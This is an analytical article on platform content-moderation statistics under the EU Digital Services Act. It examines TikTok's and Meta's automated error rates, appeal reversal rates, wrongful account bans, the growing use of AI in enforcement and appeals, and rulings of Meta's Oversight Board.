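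In the complaints part of the template, platforms report how many decisions they upheld, reversed or partly reversed, and how many complaints never led to a decision. This includes complaints about removed or hidden posts, suspended accounts, lost earnings and refused reports. The template has no line for the share of complaints that a person examined, so readers cannot tell from the published numbers whether a platform follows the rule against fully automated review.

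For automated tools, the template includes precision, accuracy and recall (the share of actual violations that the software caught). Accuracy, in its usual statistical sense, is the share of all the software's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave posts alone. When violations are rare, accuracy gives users very little information. The software in the earlier example, which removed 90,000 posts rightly and 99,900 wrongly out of 100 million, has an accuracy of 99.9 percent but a precision of 47 percent.

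Platforms choose how to calculate these figures, but they must describe their method and justify their choices. Before the template took effect, Facebook and Instagram used an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated sanctions that Meta later lifted. It was 4.1 percent for the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Meta cautions that some restored content did break the rules and that some content removed by mistake is never restored.

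The 4.1 percent figure also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In the same report, the overturn rate for Facebook posts in 24 languages ranges from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, and the lowest rate for Instagram posts is 6.1 percent, in Spanish. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the 4.1 percent must include many sanctions outside the language breakdown that Meta rarely reverses, perhaps those on fake accounts or posts without text.

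### TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025, and software removed 93.8 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok said 97.6 percent of these automated decisions were "confirmed as correct".

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaint figures from the same round of reports. TikTok decided 15,411,338 internal complaints and reversed the original decision, wholly or in part, in 46.2 percent of them.

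Software removed about 105 million pieces of content (93.8 percent of 112 million). If 2.4 percent of those removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.5 million automated mistakes. But it reversed about 7.1 million of the 15.4 million decisions that users complained about (46.2 percent), nearly three times as many. There should be fewer reversals than mistakes, because some wronged users never complain and reviewers miss some of the mistakes that reach them.

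The comparison works only if the 7.1 million reversals corrected automated removals. If even 36 percent of them did, those corrections would outnumber the mistakes TikTok stated. For TikTok's 97.6 percent figure to hold, at least 64 percent of the reversals must have another explanation.

### Why the figures may not conflict

The 2.4 percent excludes mistakes by human moderators, but those mistakes explain very little of the extra 4.6 million reversals. Human moderators made only about 6.9 million of the removals, and about two-thirds of those would have to be wrong to account for all the extra reversals.

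Complaints about other kinds of sanctions could easily explain the gap. The 112 million figure covers content but not accounts, while the complaint total covers every kind of restriction. TikTok also restricts many posts without removing them, such as by hiding them from minors or keeping them out of its main recommendation feed. In the last quarter of 2023, it removed 12.8 million items under its community guidelines and restricted 60.7 million.

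Accounts can make up a large share of the decisions a platform reverses after complaints. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) lists 4.6 million accounts and 0.56 million posts restored after complaints in the first half of 2025, so accounts made up 89 percent of these restorations. On Facebook they made up 52 percent. If TikTok's mix resembled Instagram's, its 7.1 million reversals would be compatible with 2.5 million wrongful removals, but would not confirm that number.

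Complaints from people who reported content rarely succeed, so they cannot explain the gap. In late 2023 TikTok reinstated 945,095 items after 1.59 million appeals from sanctioned users, a reversal rate of about 59 percent. People whose reports it had rejected filed 221,090 appeals, and about 6 percent succeeded. If the 2025 total includes many such appeals, the reversal rate for sanctioned users was higher than 46.2 percent.

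TikTok may also use "correct" in an unusual sense. In its report for late 2023, it defined accuracy as the share of automated decisions on videos and ads that it upheld or left in place, and error as the share it overturned, so a wrongful removal that nobody contested counted as accurate. On this definition, TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4 percent. It made 945,095 reinstatements that quarter, equal to about 7.3 percent of the videos and ads it removed, but about 1.3 percent of everything it removed or restricted. The second figure is close to the reported error rate but doesn't match it exactly, since the reinstatements include decisions by human moderators and some restored livestreaming access. The similarity suggests that tens of millions of mild restrictions, which users had less reason to contest, made the error rate look much lower than it was for removals.

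The 2025 figures could fit together in the same way. For 7.1 million reversals to be 2.4 percent of automated decisions, TikTok's software would have needed to make about 297 million decisions, including about 192 million that were not removals. This is quite plausible, since TikTok restricted over 60 million posts in a single quarter of 2023. On this reading, the 97.6 percent is roughly one minus the number of reversals per sanction, which makes it an upper limit on precision rather than an estimate of it. TikTok's phrase "confirmed as correct" could equally describe a random audit, which would be much better evidence.

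Lenient review is the explanation most favorable to TikTok's software. Suppose that all the complaints concerned automated removals, the 97.6 percent figure was accurate, and every wronged user complained and won. The other 12.9 million complaints would then have come from people who broke the rules, and reviewers would have granted 4.6 million of them, or 36 percent. Some generosity is likely, because restoring a borderline post has little downside. But if reviewers restored more than a third of these rule-breaking posts, either the review was careless or the rules were too unclear for "correct" to mean much.

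TikTok's worldwide figures count only removed videos, so complaints about accounts and hidden posts cannot inflate them. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175,302,085 videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8,360,780, or 4.8 percent. TikTok (2026) cited a figure of "fewer than 5%" of removed videos as data about its accuracy. The 4.8 percent rate is twice the 2.4 percent error rate TikTok reported for automated decisions in the EU. The two rates are compatible if TikTok also reinstated about a fifth of the 22.7 million videos that its automated systems did not take down, which is possible because people tend to handle the harder cases. Otherwise the automated error rate for removed videos was higher than 2.4 percent, or reviewers were lenient.

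Timing probably matters less. In its report for the last quarter of 2023, TikTok warned that appeals and sanctions could fall in different periods, but it decided half of sanctioned users' appeals within five hours that quarter. A backlog of several million complaints therefore seems unlikely, although some users wait months before complaining.

The most plausible explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The complaints probably cover many accounts and restricted posts, and the 97.6 percent may too. So the 46.2 percent does not mean that almost half of TikTok's removals were wrong, and the 97.6 percent cannot be taken as the precision of its removals. TikTok could largely settle the matter by publishing how many automated removals it reversed on appeal.

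### Changes over time

The figures in TikTok's earlier reports look much better but are not comparable with those for the second half of 2025. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of the year. In the second half, removals quadrupled and the stated error rate tripled, from 0.8 to 2.4 percent. The second-half total includes comments for the first time, along with videos, livestreams, ads and shop listings, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*. The template also took effect between the two reports, so the higher error rate may not mean that the software became worse.

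According to a later article in Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1 percent of the removals. People made the other 6 million or so. The article does not include complaint outcomes, and the small rise in automation is not evidence of more or fewer mistakes.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in that report, down from 6,354 in October 2024. It had 64 fewer, or about 3,670, in the second half of 2025. Divided equally among them, that period's 15.4 million complaints would come to about 4,200 each over six months, or roughly 33 per working day. A moderator could manage that many complaints about short videos, so the volume does not show that TikTok broke the rule against fully automated review. But the same moderators also decide which flagged posts to remove, and they have less time for each complaint as their numbers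 fall.

### Comparing platforms

The 30 percent reversal rate on 165 million appealed decisions comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission published it ten days before TikTok released its report for the second half of 2025, so the total presumably leaves out the 15.4 million complaints in that report.

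The reversal rate is higher in the harmonised reports. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed outcomes. TikTok accounts for a third of those complaints, and without it the rate is 35.5 percent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28 to 56 percent.

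The table combines that compilation with Meta's own reports for Facebook and Instagram, which cover the previous six months and list posts and accounts separately. The rates for the second half of 2025 include partial reversals.

| Platform | Period | Complaints | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | July–December 2025 | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | July–December 2025 | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
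| Amazon | July–December 2025 | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Instagram, closed accounts | January–June 2025 | 11,892,100 | 38.6% |
| Instagram, removed posts | January–June 2025 | 1,494,708 | 37.4% |
| Facebook, removed posts | January–June 2025 | 2,253,559 | 34.9% |
| Facebook, closed accounts | January–June 2025 | 3,802,328 | 22.7% |
| Snapchat | July–December 2025 | 130,767 | 11.8% |
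| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The platforms impose different sanctions on different people, so their reversal rates do not show that YouTube's software is almost ten times as accurate as SHEIN's. A merchant whose listing an online shop removes loses sales and may be able to get it restored by sending in a missing safety certificate. The shop then records a reversal, although the removal may have been reasonable at the time. But not every marketplace has a high reversal rate. Users of Facebook's Marketplace, where private individuals also sell, filed 141,491 complaints about removed listings, and Meta restored only 8 percent of them.

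Reversal rates vary almost as widely within Facebook, where one company wrote all the rules. I calculated the rates below from Meta's counts. They are approximate because some complaints concern posts removed in an earlier period.

| Facebook rule | Posts removed | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversals per sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7% | 55.1% | 7.6% |
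| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6% | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4% | 11.6% | 2.5% |

Meta restored 2.5 percent of the Facebook posts it removed under each of its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules, even though the reversal rate on appeal was eight times as high for cybersecurity. Few people contested a cybersecurity removal and almost all of them won, while more than a fifth contested a hateful conduct removal and most of them lost. The share of mistaken removals could be higher than 2.5 percent under either rule, depending on how many wronged users did not appeal and how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

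Complaints from people who reported content also distort comparisons. Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people who had reported a post that Facebook left up, and it removed the post in 9.8 percent of these cases. Adding them to the complaints about removed posts would lower Facebook's reversal rate from 34.9 to 23.3 percent, even though its treatment of sanctioned users would be the same. Such a complaint succeeds when Facebook missed a violation, not when it wrongly sanctioned someone. The totals in the harmonised reports include both kinds of complaint, so a platform whose users report a lot of content will tend to have a lower rate.

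Platforms can also differ in what they count as a complaint. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, Tumblr classed as invalid 159 of the 161 appeals it received from people who had reported content. A platform that leaves invalid appeals out of its decided cases will show a higher reversal rate than one that counts them as rejected.

### YouTube's suspensions for unfounded complaints

YouTube's low reversal rate in Europe is hard to compare even with the company's worldwide figures. In the second half of 2024, uploaders around the world filed about 850,000 appeals against video removals. A year later, YouTube reported 7 million complaints from the EU alone in six months. Most of these must be about something other than removed videos, perhaps comments, channels or advertising.

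YouTube also limits who can complain. Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about one for every 4.6 complaints it decided. The other very large platforms together imposed about 137,000, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for manifestly unfounded reports of illegal content.

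The suspensions could be a response to abuse. Spammers can file complaints automatically for thousands of accounts, and blocking them leaves reviewers more time for everyone else. YouTube has a lot of spam, which would also help explain why so few complaints succeed. If each suspension followed two rejected complaints that YouTube counted in its total, those complaints would make up about 3 million of the 7 million. Without them, the reversal rate would be about 17 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

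The platform that rejected the complaints also decides which ones were manifestly unfounded. A creator whose videos the software keeps misclassifying will have to complain often, and if the reviewers make the same mistake, the creator will look like someone who abuses the system. After a suspension, YouTube no longer has to process the creator's complaints, so any further mistakes will not appear among its reversals. Blocking people who usually lose would also tend to raise the reversal rate over time, because fewer weak complaints would reach the reviewers.

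## Meta's published precision and its account bans

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were correct but didn't make clear what "correct" meant, whereas Meta defines its measure. Since December 2025, Meta has published the precision of its removals on Facebook and Instagram, which it estimates by having people recheck a sample of removed posts, including posts nobody appealed. By mid-2026, roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake by this measure.

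The figures cover content, such as posts and photos. They do not cover closed accounts, where a mistake usually costs the user far more.

### Precision since January 2025

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that "one to two out of every 10" of these actions may have been mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the estimate excluded actions against large spam attacks.

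Meta then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It raised the scores at which other systems remove a post, and in some cases it required more than one layer of review. For less severe violations, it more often waited for someone to report the post. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the US, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75 percent on a weekly basis.

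Both of these US figures count mistakes, and that count falls when a platform removes fewer posts, even if each removal is no more reliable. If 15 percent of removals were wrong, for example, Meta would make 150,000 mistakes by removing one million posts and 75,000 by removing 500,000. Higher thresholds probably improved precision too, but Meta did not publish a precision figure for the US.

Social Media Today raised the same objection to the worldwide figures Meta published in December 2025, and suggested that Meta was judging itself by user complaints. Neither criticism applies to precision, which is a share of removals and is measured on samples labelled by people. The outlet's better point is that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20 percent over three quarters, so more abusive posts probably stayed up. A platform can raise its precision by acting only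 on the most obvious violations.

| Period | What Meta published | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 to 20% of removals may have been mistakes, leaving out large spam attacks | Not specified |
| January–March 2025 | Mistakes down by half since late 2024 | US |
| April–June 2025 | Mistakes down by more than 75% | US |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
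| October–December 2025 | Rate of mistakes unchanged, except that a bug briefly more than doubled them | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | Precision around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). It implies that Instagram's error share fell from just under 13 percent to about 8 percent in nine months, while Facebook's barely changed.

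The table's estimates fall from 10–20 percent to 8 or 9 percent, but they may not be comparable, because the first left out large spam attacks and Meta does not say whether the later ones do. On Facebook, Meta removes hundreds of millions of items for spam each quarter and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). If the software is unusually accurate on spam, including it would raise average accuracy even if nothing else improved.

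### "One in ten" and "fewer than one in 1,000"

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten pieces of content removed that quarter was removed by mistake. These mistakes amounted to fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content that people produced.

According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, a total of 52.7 million. With error shares of just under 10 and 13 percent, the two platforms must have removed at least 365 million and 125 million items, or about 490 million in total. The mistakes were therefore about 11 percent of all removals, which corresponds to Meta's "one in ten".

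The other figure divides the same 52.7 million by everything people posted, which Meta describes only as hundreds of billions of items. If the total was 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed about one item in 3,800.

The share of all posts removed by mistake is nearly the same as the false-positive rate, because almost all posts follow the rules. It is the right figure for someone wondering whether their next post will be wrongly removed. Anyone deciding how far to trust a removal needs the share of removals that are mistaken, which is hundreds of times higher. The share of all posts removed by mistake also falls when people simply post more.

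Social Media Today reports that 3.54 billion people use Meta's apps. If every mistake had affected a different person, about one user in 67 would have wrongly lost a post in those three months. But many people never post, and the mistakes probably fall more heavily on those who post a lot.

The 52.7 million mistakes come to about 573,000 a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions in half a sentence a bug at the end of 2025, when false positives rose by over 100 percent during "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long this lasted, which rules it affected or how many posts it later restored. At that daily rate, a week of doubled mistakes would have added about four million wrongful removals but lowered precision for the whole quarter by less than one percentage point.

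Appeals are more useful for catching this kind of sudden failure. If wrongful removals doubled, appeals should jump within days and reversals soon afterwards. A quarterly audit is better for measuring the steady level of error, including the mistakes nobody contests.

### How Meta measures precision

Meta samples removed content in multiple languages, and people label each item as violating its rules or not. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review an item, with a third to break ties. Meta calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, although its headline figures have been a single number or "more than" a number. The page defines precision clearly, but its worked example mistakenly describes the 9,800 to 9,900 correct removals in every 10,000 as incorrect.

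Meta does not publish enough detail for a reader to check the result. It does not give the sample sizes or say whether the labellers know that Meta had already removed every item they review. Knowing this might incline them to agree with the removals. The measurement covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions under Meta's rules, and Meta does not say which ones are missing.

It also doesn't break precision down by rule, by language, or between software and human reviewers. The overall figure could hide a much higher error rate outside spam. Suppose 300 million of Facebook's 365 million removals were spam and 5 percent of those were mistakes. That would be 15 million mistakes, leaving 21.5 million among the other 65 million removals, an error rate of 33 percent. These proportions are invented, but they are consistent with the published figures. Meta has the data to settle the question,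 since it measures precision for each type of harm before adding up the mistakes.

Even Meta's internal figures may be rough for small categories, because Meta uses the precision of the next larger group when a category has too few samples. If Meta made five million removals under a rule and 80 percent were correct, it would have made one million mistakes. Using a larger group's precision of 95 percent would give an estimate of 250,000.

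Changes in labelling can also affect the results. Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, meaning the estimated share of views that go to violating posts, appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. It attributed this to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers label samples. Reviewers who find more violations in a sample of viewed posts would presumably also find more in a sample of removed posts, and each one would count as a correct removal. If the reviewers who label the precision samples received the same training, some of the rise in Instagram's precision from 87 to 92 percent may reflect a change in labelling, though the new labels may well be more accurate.

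In March 2026 Meta said it was beginning to use AI to measure prevalence, but it did not say the same about precision. If Meta also uses AI to review the precision samples, a model similar to the one that removed the posts would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Restored posts

Meta also publishes how much removed content people appeal and how much it restores. Dividing the second number by the first does not give a reversal rate. According to the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta restores some posts without an appeal, when it finds a problem itself or when circumstances change. After a bug, it could restore more posts than people had appealed. People also cannot appeal some decisions that involve extreme safety concerns.

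Appeals and restorations both fell in early 2025, as Meta removed less content. The drop may mean that a smaller share of removals were mistakes, but fewer removals would have lowered both numbers even if that share had stayed the same.

For the four Facebook rules compared in the previous section, Meta reversed about 2.4 percent of its EU removals after complaints in the first half of 2025. If about 10 percent of those removals were mistakes, as was the case worldwide a few months later, complaints corrected at most a quarter of the mistakes. This is a rough estimate because the periods and places differ. But complaints could have caught every mistake under those rules only if Meta's precision was nearly 98 percent, well above any figure it has published.

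### Wrongful account bans in 2025

No comparable audit exists for accounts. Meta says it took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The great majority were surely fake, but if one action in 10,000 had been against a real person's account, about 179,000 people would have been affected in six months. NCAC (2026), an American anti-censorship group, has asked Meta to report how many accounts it deletes, what percentage of the owners appeal and how many get their accounts back.

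Without those numbers, most of the evidence comes from people who contacted journalists. In June 2025 Meta admitted that a technical error had affected some Facebook Groups, after groups for parents, birdwatchers and gamers received violation notices. It denied any wider problem, according to TechRound's summary of the BBC's reporting. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about losing their accounts. Meta had accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and some feared that the police would get involved.

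Meta can close an account over a single violation of those rules, so one wrong match can cause a closure that would take several strikes under other rules. After Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, posted a video of herself with her daughter, Meta permanently closed the Instagram business account she had spent nine years building. She appealed within minutes, and Meta rejected the appeal. SmarterArticles reports that Meta restored the account and apologised only after ABC News in Australia asked about it. Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs a children's gym in California, lost the gym's accounts, a personal account and an account for his dog. He also appealed, but he needed a television station's help to get the accounts back, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*.

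Human review did not always catch mistaken bans. According to Slashdot, the BBC reported a case in which a human moderator apparently checked a man's ban in June 2025 and agreed that he had broken the rules. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about the case, Meta banned him again on Instagram and, for the first time, on Facebook. It restored the Facebook account two days later.

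These cases show that a rejected appeal is weak evidence that the ban was right. If Archer had not found a reporter, Meta would have counted her ban as a correct decision, confirmed on review. Meta told her that it had been wrong, which suggests that it did not restore her account simply to avoid bad press. We can't estimate from these cases how common wrongful bans were, since people who reach a journalist are even less typical than people who appeal.

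### Bans in 2026

More complaints followed in March 2026. Joseph Rooks, a content strategist, said Meta had disabled his Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts on 27 March without notice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that many users saw an option to appeal, but the links required them to log in with the disabled account. Users locked out this way cannot appeal, however strong their case, so their bans would lower the appeal rate and not be counted in the reversal rate.

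That month Meta also closed the accounts of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband and had nearly a million followers. It accused her of fraud and deception, and rejected her appeal a week later. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes her case and others that the New York Times reported in July. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

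The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Their outcomes appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report:

- Meta said it had banned two by mistake, including Hanson's, and it apologised to her.
- Hackers had taken over two others, and Meta said those bans were correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. It restored the accounts anyway.
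- Meta said it had a valid reason to ban the fifth.

Two of these five bans were therefore errors if a ban is correct whenever someone used the account to break a rule, and four were errors if the owner must have broken it. One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the US. Meta had banned its organiser, Athenia Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, from six accounts in 2025, shortly after warning her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. Closing a hijacked account to stop the abuse is reasonable. But Rodney then sent identity documents, complained to regulators and messaged Meta staff, and Meta restored the group's account only after the newspaper stepped in. If Meta recorded her ban as correct and restored the account for other reasons, its data would not show her case as a mistake.

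When Meta closes every account belonging to one person, as with Rodney's six, one mistake produces several bans. The share of accounts wrongly banned can therefore differ from the share of people wrongly banned.

Wells (2026), in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*, reports that in September Meta restored the suspended Instagram accounts of LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures. Meta also said it had disabled the accounts of Albanian protest groups by mistake.

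Meta admitted no error in two Canadian cases that month. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she told the Canadian Press that she could reach only AI chatbots and that they could not help. SmarterArticles adds that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, and got another chatbot. Meta has not said which rule she broke. She found records of suspicious login attempts and suspects a hacker, but nobody has confirmed this. In the other case, a Toronto man alleges that Meta closed his accounts because of his sexuality, which Meta denies.

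### The No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the main account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during nationwide demonstrations. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the coalition could not post again until after 5 p.m. DeFrank (2026) reports in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* that the coalition demanded steps to prevent this from happening "to any account".

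Meta apologised that evening. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that the suspension was "clearly taken in error". The coalition replied that, apart from a livestream, it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then gave a different explanation. According to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026), Meta's security systems had detected a tool running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier volume. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) attributes this finding to Instagram's engineers.

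If the later explanation is right, the software detected something unusual, and the mistake was to suspend a prominent account because of it. Meta apologised before it had the right reason, which weakens any claim that its reviewers know why the software acted. An ordinary user would have had to appeal against a suspension that Meta's own spokesperson initially explained incorrectly.

Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors affecting Trump's critics. Meta did not answer his question about whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. LGBTQ+ groups have also complained of selective enforcement. In late November, the advocacy group Repro Uncensored counted more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in one week, according to Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*. These lists are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show bias on their own,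 because they contain only the accounts their compilers were looking for. Only Meta has the data for a fair test, which would compare the share of wrongly banned accounts among Trump's critics, or among LGBTQ+ users, with the share among otherwise similar accounts.

### AI in enforcement and appeals

Meta was testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in its enforcement by early 2025. By that May, it said the models outperformed people under some of its rules, and it was using them to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the posts were very unlikely to be violations.

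In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside companies for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta also introduced an AI support assistant that can explain why a post came down and what the appeal options are.

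In the announcement, Meta reported results from early tests of two systems. One caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and the other found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, which could help users whose posts no available moderator could read. It did not publish the methods behind any of these results.

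How much of the appeal process AI now handles is less clear. According to Constantin, Meta said in March that AI would both judge accounts and handle the appeals. In its own announcement, Meta was more careful, saying that people will "continue to play a key role" in how it makes the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Notebookcheck contrasts this with the bans the New York Times documented. Constantin's description and Meta's may be compatible, since people can play a key role by designing and checking a system that decides appeals, without reading individual appeals themselves. Rejections within minutes, like Ault's, suggest that software decided at least some appeals, but other cases took a week.

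Months after the announcement, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done this work. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts.

Letting AI decide appeals could make reversal data less informative. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and human reviewers restore 600 accounts. An AI reviewer that misreads the rules in the same way as the software that imposed the bans might restore only 200. Reversals would fall by two-thirds, so Meta would look more accurate even though it had made the same 1,000 mistakes and left 400 more people locked out.

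An AI reviewer may also do better than a human one, since it has time to read everything a user submits and the human moderators in some of these cases did badly. Which is better depends on how many wrongful bans each catches, and reversal rates don't measure that.

### Whether the new tools make fewer mistakes

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that the new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. "Mistakes" most naturally means wrongful sanctions, in which case the claim describes a modest improvement.

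Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 flagged posts break a rule, and human reviewers remove 24,000 of those along with 2,667 innocent posts. Ten percent of their removals are wrong. AI that catches 10 percent more violations and makes 13 percent fewer mistakes would remove 26,400 violating posts and about 2,320 innocent ones, so about 8 percent of its removals would still be wrong.

But "mistakes" could also include violations that reviewers miss. Under that definition, the human reviewers make 8,667 mistakes, of which 2,667 are wrongful removals and 6,000 are missed violations. The AI makes 13 percent fewer, or about 7,540. It misses only 3,600 violations, so the other 3,940 mistakes would be wrongful removals, 48 percent more than the human reviewers made. Its error share would be 13 percent. Both of Meta's percentages would be true even though more innocent people would lose their posts. Roberts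 was talking about reducing enforcement mistakes, so this reading is less likely, but Meta should say which definition it is using.

The figures also depend on how Meta ran the comparison. For a fair test, the AI and the human reviewers would have to judge the same posts with the same information. The result also depends on who decides which judgments were right. If the first human reviewer's decisions count as correct, the AI can never score higher than that reviewer, and if another AI model decides, the test may favor the AI.

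An average of 13 percent can also hide large differences between rules. In Meta's March test on sexual solicitation, AI made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the tools still do that well there, their average improvement under the other rules must be less than 13 percent, and they could be getting worse under some. Meta has not published a figure for child exploitation, where a false accusation probably does the most damage.

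A lower error share also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total, because AI can check far more posts than human staff could. In the example above, AI that checked twice as many similar posts would remove about 4,640 innocent ones, versus 2,667 for the human reviewers, even though each of its removals was more likely to be right.

Even a flawless comparison on posts would provide little evidence about accounts, because deciding whether to close an account can involve its login history, the owner's other accounts and the possibility that a hacker is using it. Meta says its AI recognised one account takeover from a combination of changes that would each look harmless to a human reviewer, which is encouraging. But according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026.

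Roberts also replied that Meta's older tools had imposed all five of the bans the newspaper raised. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new AI. Rodney's ban dates from 2025, before Meta announced the change. But the reply does not explain why Meta rejected Hanson's appeal or show that the new tools would have spared her account. Meta plans to replace the older tools over several years, so many users will continue to face them, and some of the staff who could have corrected the tools' mistakes are already gone.

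## Rulings of Meta's Oversight Board

Many people whose wrongful Meta bans were lifted had first contacted a journalist. Users who lose an appeal over a post can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta announced in 2018 and funds through an irrevocable trust. The Board's members do not work for Meta, and Meta has promised to carry out their rulings on individual posts.

The Board can ask Meta how a sanction came about and publish the answers. This makes its rulings a good source on how automated enforcement goes wrong, but the Board hears too few cases to show how often this happens.

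### How a case reaches the Board

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board only after losing an appeal to Meta. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, with appeals up by a third from the year before.

| 2024 | Count |
|---|---|
| Appeals received | 558,235 |
| Standard decisions (full review) | 32 |
| Expedited decisions (urgent cases) | 2 |
| Summary decisions (Meta reversed itself) | 31 |
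| All decisions | 65 |

That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, although some decisions cover several posts and some concern appeals from the year before.

Few disputes are appealed to the Board. In February 2024 alone, people sent Meta more than 7 million appeals over posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years. In all of 2024, the Board received at most about 90,000 appeals from people who wanted a post restored under the same rules. Use of the Board also varies widely by region. The United States and Canada accounted for 33 percent of the cases submitted, and sub-Saharan Africa for 3 percent.

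The Board's staff draw up a shortlist of cases, and a committee of members chooses from it. They give priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The criteria do not include how typical a case is.

When the Board raises a case with Meta, the company reviews the post again and often decides that its original decision was wrong. According to the Board's first annual report, which covers the period to the end of 2021, this happened in 51 of the 130 cases the Board had shortlisted. Since 2023 the Board has dealt with many such cases in summary decisions, which are short rulings on Meta's original mistake, but it still rules on some in full.

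The 2024 report does not give the number of standard and expedited decisions that overturned Meta. But Meta reversed itself in all 31 summary decisions, so at least 48 percent of the year's decisions went against its original judgment. According to the first annual report, the Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 decisions.

### What an overturn rate can show

Three parties filtered the sample behind the 48 percent reversal rate. Meta had already restored the posts its reviewers recognised as mistakes, the remaining users cared enough to appeal twice, and the Board looked for cases that seemed troubling.

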